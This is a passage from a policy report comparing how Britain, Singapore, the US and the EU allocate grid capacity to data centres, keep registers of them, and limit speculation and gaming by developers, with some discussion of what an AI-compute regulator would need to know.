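The government could quite easily add a safety condition to the five tests, such as model evaluations like those in the revoked US executive order, because the tests are policy rather than law. Ministers will keep the tests under review, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). A later government could remove a safety condition just as easily. Writing safety terms into the connection rules would be legally riskier, because the government may use its temporary power only to improve how connections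 are managed.

### Why the government wants to choose

The government's case starts with how little it costs to hold a place in the queue. This is a good argument for charging more, but it doesn't explain why ministers should decide who connects first. A stronger reason for ministers to decide is that a project's value to the country may differ from what its developer would pay. In the port example, a connection in 2036 would let the port replace its equipment with electric machinery on schedule. Waiting until 2040 would lock in carbon emissions until 2046, which would harm people who have no say in what the port pays for power.

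HM Treasury makes a similar argument for AI. As the NHS and the armed forces come to depend on AI, the Treasury wants enough computing capacity in the UK to protect them from any worldwide shortage. It wants 6 GW of AI capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all the UK's data centres today.

Even a strict fee could leave far more than 6 GW in the queue. National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* reports that 71 data centres, totalling about 20 GW, have made a financial commitment and a final investment decision. That figure covers data centres of all kinds, and some may not be due by 2030, but it suggests that Britain may have to choose between serious projects as well as remove weak ones.

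The government is also considering regional targets for data centres, which would limit them much as its energy plan limits batteries and solar farms. Developers could then no longer escape a limit by turning a battery project into a data centre. Projects at an advanced stage might be exempt, although similar protections let far more batteries into the new queue than the government had planned.

Officials expect only modest effects from reservation and reallocation at first. They have not quantified the benefits or the cost of delays to other projects.

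### How developers might game the list

Designation would give developers a reason to spend less effort holding an early place in the queue and more persuading the government. No list exists yet, so there appears to be no documented case of anyone gaming it. The risks below are inferences from the draft rules and the pilot.

The most obvious risk is that developers would exaggerate the investment and jobs they will bring. Jobs "safeguarded" are especially hard to check, because nobody can observe how many would otherwise have disappeared. The government similarly credits the informal service that preceded the pilot with "secured or safeguarded" investment of more than £35 billion, but does not show how much of this would have gone ahead anyway.

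Capital investment also rises with the size of a project, so a developer might score higher by proposing 600 MW instead of 300 MW. The commitment fee would discourage this.

Sponsors may not check these promises strictly. A mayor who wants a data centre has little reason to question a generous jobs forecast, and a minister who has publicly backed a project may be reluctant to remove it from the list. There is no evidence that sponsors have passed false figures, but the arrangement relies on people with an interest in the outcome to check them.

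A landowner might also seek designation to sell the site. Legal 500 tells investors that strategic eligibility could significantly change the relative value of sites. Under the draft rules, NESO would consult the government if a listed project changed technology, but the rules don't appear to address a change of owner or allow for removing a project that fails to deliver the jobs or investment promised.

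Reserved capacity may also go unused. Until 2028, the developer in the 500 MW example could keep or abandon its reservation at almost no cost, because it would have no contract and so would not yet owe the commitment fee, which would be between about £119 million and £356 million for a site that size. If it lost interest, electricity consumers would probably pay for any works already under way. The government says its reservations would copy NESO's existing process, in which reservations have an expiry date, but it has not said how long they would last.

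No AI Growth Zone appears to have received reserved or reallocated capacity yet. Two other prominent sites, neither described as a zone in news coverage, show some of the practical difficulties.

The first is Loughton, the delayed project that Microsoft left in October. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reports that Keir Starmer promoted it when he was prime minister and that it was due to open in 2027 with a 90 MW supply. In March 2026 the site was still a scaffolding yard. A minister's support evidently did not mean that the project was ready or that the grid could supply it. The draft rules might not have helped either, because they cover only the transmission network, while the Covenant also promises support for projects on local networks.

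The second is Teesworks, a former industrial estate in north-east England. IT Pro's *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* reports that a new substation will provide about 1,440 MW there by the end of 2029. The company that runs the estate's private electricity network holds the contract and will supply the businesses on the site. Planning documents describe a huge data centre, but the region's mayor, Ben Houchen, says the contract means that "we can finally compete for those projects". This suggests that at least some of the capacity has no firm customer yet. Customers may well sign up by 2029, but a government that reserves power for a zone would also risk the power going unused.

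### Objections from projects left off the list

Any developer queued behind a designated project could wait longer through no fault of its own. The government accepts that projects without priority may face costly delays, but argues that few projects will be designated and that the system will remain open to everyone else.

Excluded developers could reply that clearing the queue might solve much of the problem without favouring anyone. In its *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026), Ofgem says projects that are unlikely to progress are delaying viable ones, including those the government considers strategically important. If the fee removes enough weak projects, selected and unselected projects could both connect sooner. But designation would matter most at substations with too little capacity for all the serious projects, because the fee can't add capacity there.

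A more serious objection concerns contracts that developers already hold. The Covenant states that the government will, where necessary, help transfer connection contracts dated before 2030 to strategic data centres. The consultation response says only that the government is considering such transfers, "without affecting network design or other demand customers". Neither document explains whether the current holder must consent or would receive compensation.

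Lenders may have financed a project because of its connection date, so a compulsory transfer could put the developer in breach of its loan. The mere possibility of a transfer might make other projects harder to finance. But if compensation were generous, a speculator with an early connection date could hold on to it and wait for the government to arrange a sale.

The tests may also deter some of the projects the government wants. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) warns that adding requirements always risks discouraging investment. Developers would have to judge whether getting power earlier is worth the cost of local investment plans, British suppliers and the other commitments.

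### Could an auction choose instead?

The government asked in March whether it should auction capacity for strategic projects. It suggested that auctions could allocate capacity that becomes available where many large projects want to connect, and capacity that it has reserved in advance. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's list of the Covenant's support measures does not include auctions.

The main argument for an auction is that developers would have to back their claims with money. A company can easily promise a thousand jobs, but it would lose a lot of money if it bid high for a project that then failed. An auction would also reduce the scope for lobbying, and the proceeds could lower other customers' bills.

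The main argument against auctioning capacity is that the highest bidder may not be the project the country most needs. Suppose the port would gain £20 million from connecting four years early and a data centre developer would gain £50 million from the same capacity. The developer would outbid the port, even if the port's lower emissions were worth another £40 million to the public. Large technology companies could also outbid smaller firms with sound plans, or pay extra to keep a rival out. At a substation that suits only one or two projects, there might be too few bidders for the price to reflect what the capacity is worth.

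An auction alone wouldn't stop speculation either. A powered land firm could buy capacity and wait for a better offer, so winners would still need to lodge security and meet milestones.

The government could combine the two methods by reserving capacity for an AI Growth Zone and then auctioning it among developers that meet the Covenant's tests. Ministers would still decide what the capacity is for, but not which company gets it. Bidders could compete on quality as well as price, as they do in Singapore's scored competitions for data centre capacity.

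## Singapore: awarding data centre power by competition

Every few years, Singapore's government decides how much capacity to allow for large new data centres, invites companies to compete for it and picks the proposals it prefers. There is no queue, so an unsuccessful bidder has no place in line to hold or sell. The two rounds so far have awarded about 280 MW in total, far less than many single sites in Texas have requested.

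Two government agencies run the contests. The Economic Development Board (EDB) attracts investment, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates the digital industry.

### The pause that came first

Singapore approved 14 data centres on state industrial land in the five years to early 2021, with a combined capacity of 768 MW, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. The trade ministry (MTI) gave Parliament these figures in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) to explain why the government had told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing growth. The government stopped releasing state land for data centres and halted their development on existing state land. It could therefore stop most building without changing grid connection rules.

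Its reasons were the electricity, water and land that data centres use, and the country's climate commitments. Data centres consumed about 7 per cent of Singapore's electricity in 2020, up from 5.3 per cent a year earlier, according to *Singapore confirms data centre permit process will kick off next quarter*, an article on the property news site Mingtiandi.

The pause lasted until 2022, but capacity still grew from about 1,000 MW in 2021 to more than 1,600 MW by October 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* includes the 200 MW awarded that August in the later figure. The first contest added only 80 MW, so much of the remaining growth probably came from sites approved before the pause, unless the two totals count capacity differently.

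### Two calls for applications

EDB (2022) announced the pilot contest without saying how much capacity was available. Analysts expected about 60 MW to go to at most three winners, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. The agencies awarded about 80 MW to four applicants. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023) cites the quality of the proposals, so strong bids may have increased the total.

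The second call was closer to a contest for a fixed quantity. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) offered at least 200 MW, and possibly more for bidders with new sources of green energy. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) reports that the winners received exactly 200 MW. The bid deadline in the table comes from a law firm's note, Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*.

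| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Deadline for bids | 21 November 2022 | 31 March 2026 |
| Result | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW, in four shares of 50 MW |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |
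| Energy efficiency (PUE) | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | A plan, with no minimum share in the published summary | At least 50% of the site's power |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Singapore measures a data centre's capacity by the power available to that equipment. A winning 50 MW site with a PUE of 1.25 would therefore draw about 62.5 MW at full load, and the four sites together would draw about 250 MW.

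The other criteria are much less precise. In both calls, bidders had to state how much they would invest and spend, and propose other business activities that would benefit the economy, such as research. They also had to show how the project would strengthen Singapore as a technology hub. The second call added training for workers and gave more attention to AI. The published criteria for both calls do not require bidders to have a compute offtaker or pay a deposit.

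The agencies later confirmed all four pilot awards, according to IMDA's *Call for Application*, but construction has been slow. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, broke ground on 25 July 2025, two years after the result, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025). The Straits Times' *Equinix to Build 6th Data Centre in Singapore With 348M Investment* (2024) reports that Equinix received 20 MW and expected to open its site in the first quarter of 2027. If it does, the first power will arrive about three and a half years after the award. There appears to be no official progress report on the four sites.

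The government has been slow too. In July 2023, the agencies hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the next award took 37 months. They plan to review whether a third call is needed 18 to 24 months after the second result. A company with a customer ready to sign in 2024 could not have bid until the end of 2025.

### How officials compare the bids

EDB says only that officials assess proposals "holistically". The published documents give no weights, scores or minimum marks. They also omit the size of each bid, the names of the unsuccessful bidders and the reasons for rejecting them. Outsiders cannot tell how much extra research spending would make up for a weaker energy plan, or whether the winners were clearly better than the fifth-placed bidder.

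Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the weights vague. If they published a formula that gave ten points for every hundred jobs, bidders would promise whatever number of jobs won the most points. But vague weights make it hard to show that a decision was unfair, and they give bidders more reason to spend money on presentation and lobbying.

The timetable probably also favoured companies that were already talking to officials. EDB's *Launch of second data centre call for application* (2025) states that registration of interest closed on 5 December 2025, four days after the launch.

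Companies can also apply for capacity outside the competition, directly through EDB's Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. The scheme is for companies with "uniquely differentiated value propositions" that offer unusually large economic or strategic benefits. EDB's documents on the two calls do not show how much capacity the scheme has awarded. If it awards a lot, the best-connected companies may prefer to negotiate through the scheme rather than compete.

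The government announced in 2024 that it would provide at least 300 MW of extra capacity, but the digital ministry told Parliament in March 2026 that there was no predetermined upper limit (MDDI, 2026). Companies that lose a contest can therefore lobby for another one.

### What happens to a winner that breaks its promises

The public summaries of both calls include no construction deadline and no penalty for missing one. The agencies may have put such terms in documents they gave to bidders, but outsiders can't check.

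Singapore's Parliament passed the *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) on 7 October 2026. It will give IMDA clearer powers once it takes effect, on a date that the minister appoints. Operating a data centre with 3 MW or more of computing capacity will then require a licence, except for exempt users such as government bodies. A company would have to divide a 50 MW project among 17 sites to stay below that threshold, so splitting is much less attractive than in Texas or Britain.

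Each licence will specify how many megawatts of computing equipment the site may run. IMDA can also turn a bidder's commitments into licence conditions, including a date for starting operations, and can change those conditions later. If a consortium wins, the company it sets up must adopt every commitment in the original application.

IMDA has several ways to deal with a breach:

- It can revoke the licence, or suspend it for up to a year, if the breach is serious enough.
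- For lesser breaches, it can shorten the licence, reduce the permitted megawatts, change the conditions or issue a formal reprimand.
- It can fine the operator up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

The fine may not do much to make winners build on time, and a late winner has more to fear from losing its licence. The fine applies to a licensee that continues to operate the data centre after the breach, so it is unclear whether IMDA could use it against a winner that has not opened. A new company might also have no turnover in Singapore, which would limit the fine to S$1 million. For a 50 MW site, that is S$20,000 (about US$15,600) per MW, compared with the US$50,000 per MW that developers had to lodge for Batch Zero in Texas.

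The law deals more precisely with broken promises about energy. Suppose a winner agrees to limit its use of gas-fired electricity, and keeping that promise would cost it S$60 million a year in power bills. It instead uses more gas than agreed, pays S$45 million for power and spends S$3 million on carbon credits to offset the extra emissions. IMDA could fine it and also order it to hand over the S$12 million it saved. If IMDA discovered the breach and made that order, the operator would gain nothing by promising green power and then buying cheaper power.

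No such calculation exists for jobs or research. When IMDA decides whether to act on a broken economic promise, it must consider the opinion of EDB, which helped to choose the winners and may be reluctant to admit that it chose badly. The public can't check whether each company has kept its promises, because EDB describes the winners' commitments only as a group.

The law also restricts resale by voiding any licence transfer that IMDA has not approved. An owner could still sell the company that holds the licence, the same loophole as in Ohio. The sale would not need IMDA's permission, but the company would have to tell IMDA within seven days of learning that anyone had acquired 5 per cent or more of it. Lawyers already expect such deals. In Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators*, one advises investors and buyers to account for the winners'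 commitments in any transaction.

### Does a contest prevent speculation?

A contest removes the main reason for speculative claims in a queue. A company gains nothing by applying years before it is ready, and it can't collect cheap early places. Planning is also much easier, because planners know that the second call will add 200 MW of computing capacity, all on Jurong Island, an industrial area where the government has set aside land for up to 700 MW of data centres. They don't have to guess which of several hundred applications are real.

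Capacity awarded by competition can still sit unused. Once the agencies had awarded the pilot's 80 MW, no other company could claim it while the winners prepared to build. A winner might delay to see whether demand improves, and would lose little by waiting if it had paid no deposit. There is no evidence that any winner has done this, and two years of design and permitting before construction may be normal on a crowded island.

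Developers that would have exaggerated their readiness in a queue may exaggerate their benefits in a contest. A company that promises 60 per cent green power has an advantage over one that promises 50, even if neither has secured the fuel. The eligible sources include low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, and EDB describes some of them as new and innovative. An honest bidder might therefore lose to one that is too optimistic. The licence conditions could correct this, but only years later, when IMDA would probably be reluctant to revoke the licence because that would mean closing a working data centre.

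The results of the second call fit the suspicion that contests favour large incumbents. According to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*, the four winners already had 22 of Singapore's roughly 70 data centres. Keppel also has 1,900 MW of power stations on Jurong Island, where every winner has to build. Equinix won in both rounds.

The pilot results were more mixed, since DayOne had not built a large data centre in Singapore before. Incumbents may also win because they are better at running efficient sites. Without the names and scores of the other bidders, outsiders cannot tell whether skill or favouritism explains the results. The new law will probably strengthen the advantage of established companies, because IMDA must consider an applicant's experience of running data centres, although experience gained abroad will count. Ofgem rejected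 a similar test because it could exclude newcomers.

A large company might bid partly to keep a rival out. This would work better in Singapore, with four winners and at least two years between rounds, than in a long queue. This is an inference from the incentives, and there is no published evidence that any company has done it.

### Demand that moves to Johor

Companies that can't get capacity in Singapore can build nearby, most obviously in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, and serve many of the same customers. Singapore-based operators were expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines during the pause, according to Mingtiandi. Pinsent Masons reports that Singapore's shortage has benefited Malaysia and other markets in the region.

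The companies treat the two sides of the border as connected. News Hub Asia describes DayOne's Singapore site as the anchor of a strategy covering Singapore, Johor and Indonesia's Riau Islands. Officials have encouraged this to some extent. When EDB announced the pilot winners, it praised proposals that linked computing in Singapore with data centres offshore. Some of the displacement is therefore deliberate policy, which keeps the most valuable activity in Singapore and lets neighbours host the rest.

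This evidence shows the direction of the movement but not its size. Some companies would have built in Johor anyway, for cheaper land or to serve Malaysian customers. A better test would be to trace where the unsuccessful bidders, more than 16 in each round, built instead, but nobody appears to have published such a study. Members of Parliament asked in October 2026 whether the new licensing rules would drive investment to regional rivals. Those rivals may not stay open to everyone, because Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026 while it wrote national standards.

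Displacement would matter greatly if Singapore used its contests to govern AI. None of the published criteria concerns the safety of AI models, but the new law lets IMDA attach any condition to a licence, so officials could ask bidders to accept model evaluations and enforce that commitment through the licence. Each 50 MW site could run about 38,000 H100s, which at half their peak speed could perform roughly 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that with 8-bit. A developer that disliked the condition could train the same model in Johor and use its Singapore site only to serve customers.

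## Registers of data centres in the United States and Europe

Singapore's new licences will give officials a record of almost every sizeable data centre in the country. Officials elsewhere mostly have to rely on a register or a survey to find out who uses power for computing. Since registration gives no right to power, companies gain less from inventing projects for a register than for a connection queue. They have more reason to stay off the register or to reveal as little as possible.

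American officials want better records of data centres mainly to prevent blackouts and improve forecasts, while the European Union (EU) wants such records to help save energy. The table compares the EU's scheme with surveys by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and a planned register run by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. None of these schemes was designed to govern AI.

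| | NERC registration | EIA pilot surveys | EU reporting scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Needs FERC's approval | Voluntary, with a mandatory survey planned | Binding since 2024 |
| Who reports | Owners and operators of computing sites | 196 companies in three areas | Data centre operators |
| Threshold | 50 MW, connected at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more | At least one site per company | 500 kW of computing equipment |
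| Main data | Names and functions, then technical data under the standards | Energy, site, servers and cooling | Energy use, renewable share and cooling efficiency |
| What the public sees | Names and functions | Statistics | National and EU totals |
| Checks | Compliance audits | Self-reported answers | Self-reported, with no direct link to meters |
| Penalty | Fines for breaking a standard | None | Set by each member state |

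### NERC's register of large computing sites

NERC's standards have so far applied to companies that run the grid and its power stations, and rarely to their customers. The law firm Steptoe calls the plan to register data centres a transformative shift.

NERC changed course because data centres had started to disconnect from the grid in large groups. When a fault disturbs the voltage, a data centre's protective equipment may switch the site to backup power. If dozens of sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs. In July 2024, a line fault led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand, most of which did not return for hours. In a larger event on 22 July 2026, demand in the PJM region fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. PJM restored the balance in nine minutes,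 within the 30 that NERC allows, but the chair of its operating committee said the sites were disconnecting too early.

NERC's first draft, in April 2026, covered sites with a connected load of at least 20 MW, a connection of at least 60 kV and at least 1 MW of computing. In August, NERC (2026) proposed separate categories for owners and operators and raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. If cooling and other equipment take a fifth of the power, a 50 MW site can run about 30,000 H100s and a 20 MW site about 12,000. The higher thresholds may make little difference to blackouts, which depend on the biggest sites, but they would leave a lot of computing out of a register that could be used to govern AI.

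FERC had already made the work compulsory in a July order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which gave NERC until 31 December to submit its first standards and the criteria for registration. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC has supported registration from the start, so it will probably approve some version, but no data centre has to register under the new categories until it does.

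Registration reveals fairly little. Its main purpose is to identify the companies that must obey the standards, which could require much more information. In *Information Is Power*, a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, Maksimov expects registered sites to provide their peak demand, protection settings and computer models, along with real-time and day-ahead consumption. How much of this NERC collects will depend on the standards that FERC approves and on a second set that NERC plans for 2027.

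Steptoe calculates that a data centre would face a $17.5 million penalty under FERC's guidelines if it broke a standard meant to prevent an event like the one in July 2024. A good compliance programme could halve that. The figure applies to a violation that causes a large loss of demand, so a company that only gave a wrong address or understated its capacity would presumably pay far less.

PJM has already changed the purpose of its proposed registry once. In July, its board wanted a mandatory list of large customers whose supply PJM might cut when the grid was under strain, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). Customers would have had good reason to stay off that list, whereas the version PJM filed in November may tempt them to overstate their existing service.

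### The American energy surveys

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the US government's energy statistics, launched three voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in March 2026. They cover Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The EIA asked 196 companies to report on at least one facility each, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026). The questions cover each site's power sources, power consumption, servers and cooling.

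These surveys cannot produce a complete register even if every company replies, because a company with ten data centres could satisfy the request by describing only one. If it can choose which one, it will probably pick a site that is efficient or commercially unimportant.

The EIA plans a second round of pilots in at least three more states, with questions on floor area, behind-the-meter generation and computing equipment. Its head told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley in April that the pilots would help shape a mandatory national survey. Maksimov points out that this is only a stated intention, which a new head or a smaller budget could undo. She wants Congress to require the survey, and she wants AI data centres to report training and inference separately.

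Registers would fill a gap in what operators publish. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators of AI data centres, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from that of the rest of the company. Other companies may combine it with the electricity used by offices or, in Amazon's case, warehouses and grocery shops.

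### Reporting in the EU and Norway

The EU started with a voluntary code of conduct in 2008 and made reporting compulsory for larger data centres in 2024. The reporting threshold is 500 kW, which is about a hundredth of NERC's and enough to run about 385 H100s. In principle, the scheme therefore covers every European site that could matter for training advanced AI, except any that are legally exempt, such as those used only for defence.

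The quality of the data is a bigger problem than the threshold. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) write in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that operators report periodically, after the fact and often in coarse categories. The records lack consistent identifiers and direct links to electricity meters. If an operator used 60 gigawatt-hours in a year and reported 40, the network company's meter would record the full 60, but officials could not match the two records automatically. Wang and colleagues warn that some operators may under-report when they face costs or regulatory pressure, but the paper documents no case under the EU scheme.

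They propose to record each site's computing capacity, cooling, number of racks and floor area, and to link the entry to the site's meter. For older, unregistered sites, they suggest software that recognises a data centre from its steady, round-the-clock consumption. Studies they cite put the accuracy of such software above 85 to 90 per cent. Because data centres are rare, most of the buildings it flagged would still be something else. If software that is right 90 per cent of the time examined 10,000 buildings, of which 100 were data centres, it would find 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 other buildings. Inspectors would still have to check all 1,080 flagged buildings to identify the 90 data centres.

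Norway has required data centre operators to register with its communications authority, Nkom, since a new law took effect in January 2025. When ministers announced the plan in 2024, they wanted to know who owned and managed each data centre and what services it offered, partly to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Such information is closer to what an AI regulator would want than energy statistics are. But an operator that rents out space could truthfully describe its service as hosting and disclose little about what its customers do.

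### How companies could avoid or blur an entry

Companies could split a project to stay below a threshold, most easily under NERC's rules. A developer could provide 100 MW of computing from three sites of just under 50 MW each, but would need more than 200 sites to stay below the EU's threshold. Under NERC's August definition, separate buildings on one campus would not be enough, because it counts "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location" as one site, according to Texas RE's *NERC Registration Criteria for Computational Loads*. The developer would probably argue instead about where one location ends. A developer might also avoid registration through the voltage test, since a 60 MW site with a 69 kV connection would have met the April criteria but appears to fall outside the later ones.

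Shell companies are harder to deal with, because many developers have a legitimate reason to set up a separate company for each site. NERC defines the owner as the entity that "owns and maintains" the site, so a company with an unfamiliar name and only one building would qualify. The company would not escape the penalties, because it would own a very valuable asset. But a reader of the register might not realise that the same group controlled 20 such companies. Nobody has shown that developers have used shell companies to evade a data centre register.

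An accurate entry can also mislead. NERC's threshold refers to connected load, which is closer to what a site could draw than to what it actually draws. Given the gap between approved and actual demand in Texas, a register of capacity alone would greatly exaggerate how much computing was done there. But a record of consumption reveals little about a new site that could triple its use within a year, so officials need both figures and the date on which each applied.

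Finally, a company could report accurately but claim that almost everything is confidential. This is partly a matter of principle, but it also makes the other methods harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare entries.

The best-documented failure so far is that companies don't respond, as happened with the earlier EIA pilot and Texas's water survey. The EIA pilot was voluntary, so the companies that ignored it broke no rule, and no company can yet have broken NERC's new rules.

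### The fields that matter for AI governance

An AI regulator would need to know who ultimately owns a data centre, who uses its computing capacity, how many AI chips it holds and what they are used for. Existing registers were built for other purposes, so they cover these subjects unevenly.

A regulator needs to know who owns each data centre so that it can hold someone responsible and add up a company's capacity across its sites. NERC would record the owner and operator of each site, and the EU scheme also covers both. Norway and ERCOT collect ownership information as well. The legal owner may be separated from the controlling company by several other companies, so a useful register would require the name of the ultimate parent and give it the same identifier in every entry.

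The company that uses a data centre's computing power may matter more than the site's owner. A property firm that rents a whole building to an AI company has little say in which models the tenant trains there. NERC's April draft came close to covering such tenants, as it applied to an end user "or an entity that hosts end users", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). The August version applies to the site's owner and operator, so a tenant that does not operate the site may never appear in the register. Britain's proposed milestones would do better, because a developer that leases or sells its site would have to show a contract with a customer. But the developer would have to show the contract before the site connects, and tenants can change afterwards.

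None of the American or European schemes is known to require a count of AI chips. The EIA's questions about servers come closest, and the second survey may add detail. Without a count, officials would have to estimate the number of chips from megawatts, and their estimates would become less accurate as more buildings held a mix of old and new chips. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would include chip serial numbers in its register.

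Workload is the hardest field to verify. NERC's definition of a computing site includes AI training, running AI for customers (inference), cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software, so an entry would not show whether a site was used for AI. Under Maksimov's proposal, operators would be asked to report training and inference separately. An operator trying to avoid a limit on training could label some of it as something else, and the EIA would struggle to prove otherwise from annual totals.

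NERC wants fast measurements for other reasons, but they could also help an AI regulator check declared workloads. Kimpson and colleagues' method for detecting training depends on such measurements, but most large sites have no real-time monitoring of this kind, so engineers investigating a disturbance have to use recordings taken nearby. In a May alert, NERC (2026) asked grid companies for fault recorders and other instruments, among other measures. A regulator could compare a site's declared workload with its power use if it had access to the recordings and the equipment recorded continuously, not just during faults.

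The EIA could collect all four fields through its mandatory survey, which would be national and would already ask about servers. But statistical agencies often get candid answers by promising to use them only for statistics, and such a promise would prevent the EIA from telling a regulator which company had exceeded a limit. Registration with NERC is meant for enforcement, but only of rules about the grid.

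### Publication, trade secrets and security

Maksimov argues for disclosure by recalling the oil shortages of 1973. The US government depended on figures that oil companies provided voluntarily, and many Americans suspected that the shortage was not real. Congress responded by creating the agencies that became the EIA. The parallel with data centres is fairly close, because utilities are asking households to help pay for new power lines based on forecasts they can't check.

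She does not think every entry has to be public, and suggests that the EIA could combine and anonymise the answers before releasing them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, goes further. Its *Clearinghouse* proposes state and federal websites with information on every data centre, paid for by a fee on large users of electricity. It cites a California bill, AB 1577, which would require monthly reports on energy, water and on-site generation as a condition of a permit. Tying reports to a permit would let the state act when a data centre fails to report, which the EIA cannot do in its pilots.

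Publishing individual entries also lets more people check the register. A local journalist may notice that a data centre listed as operating has not been built, and a rival may know that two listed landlords are the same company. Statewide totals hide these details. Totals may also fail to protect the companies, since a total for a county with only one data centre reveals that data centre's figure.

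Companies have a reasonable objection to publishing detailed electricity consumption. If a site serves a single AI developer, competitors could use monthly figures to work out when the developer started a large training run, how fast it was expanding and how much capacity stood idle. Maksimov notes that few companies publish comprehensive figures, because they regard them as proprietary. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to delay publication or keep monthly data confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide a site's owner or approximate capacity, since neighbours can usually see the building and its grid connection is often already public.

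Security is a better reason for officials to withhold some technical information. An attacker who knew the voltage at which each data centre disconnects could work out where damaging a line would disconnect many of them at once. The July 2026 event began with an ordinary fault, so this risk is plausible. Protection settings and detailed grid models should probably stay with grid operators and regulators.

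The same security argument is harder to apply to company names. Michael Mabee, who has sued FERC over its refusal to identify companies that broke reliability standards, points out in a court statement that NERC already publishes the names and functions of every registered company. He calls it "disingenuous" to treat a list of past violators as more dangerous than that public list (*5th Declaration of Michael Mabee*, 2025). The statement gives only his side of the dispute, but the public list does make it difficult to claim that a company's name is a security risk in itself.

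Few operators in Texas agreed to release their audit answers, which suggests that operators are unlikely to publish much by choice. An AI regulator could do without published data if it had a legal right to see the confidential entries. It would then have to find split sites and hidden owners itself, using records that several agencies hold under different names.

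## Comparing the cases: which design features stop which kinds of gaming

Companies tend to avoid registering, but they request too much grid capacity when officials allocate it. The table compares the cases. Britain's commitment fee and its list of designated projects are still proposals.

| Case | What officials allocate | Entry cost | Progress test | Duplicates | Sanction | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
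| US power plants, Order No. 2023 | Place in a group study | $5,000 fee and $55,000–250,000 deposit | Control of 90% of the land | One site can't support several requests unless it is big enough | Withdrawal penalties | Queue fell from nearly 2,600 to 2,061 GW in two years; cause unclear |
| British power plants | Queue place and date | No new fee yet | Land or planning, and fit with national plan | Neither test looks for them | No connection date | Queue fell from over 700 to 283 GW |
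| Texas, Batch Zero | Place in a group study | $50,000 per MW | Land and equipment orders | Disclosure within Texas | Removal from the group | 302 GW left out, but still in the queue |
| AEP Ohio | Capacity under a long contract | $10,000–100,000 study fee, then collateral from weaker firms | Site control; 60 days to sign | No specific rule | Minimum bill; construction costs | Over 30 GW of requests became 5.6 GW of contracts |
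| PJM forecast | Place in the demand forecast | None | Contract and financial commitment for early years | Utilities must ask customers | Exclusion from forecast | 2030 forecast fell by 875 MW |
| British commitment fee | Queue place | £237,500–712,500 per MW | Customer, equipment, finance | Each request needs its own fee | Forfeiture; loss of place | None yet |
| British designated projects | Priority or reserved capacity | None before the contract | Government sponsor and scoring | No specific rule | Unsettled | None yet |
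| Singapore | Share of a fixed total | No published deposit | Scored bid | The fixed total limits them | Fines or loss of licence, once the new law takes effect | About 280 MW awarded |
| Registers | Nothing | None | None | No common identifier | Varies | Nine replies in a US pilot of 50 sites |

The results are hard to compare because Ohio's figure counts signed contracts, Texas's counts projects left out of a study, and the US queue for power plants shrank while market conditions were also changing. The most important result is how many of the remaining data centres will use the power they asked for, and none of the cases shows this yet.

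The largest reductions in requested capacity seem to have come when developers were asked to confirm that they still wanted it. In central Ohio, developers withdrew about 20 GW before a study that cost around $300 per MW. In Britain, developers opted out for about 60 per cent of the capacity that ended up without a connection date, and most of the requests left out of Batch Zero seem never to have tried to qualify. A deadline and a small fee can clear out abandoned requests, but queue places that developers hold for resale need a stronger deterrent.

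### How large a deposit has to be

In *The New Race for Power*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig compares a cheap place in the British queue to a free call option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed today. A deposit puts a price on that option, and a simple model shows how high that price has to be.

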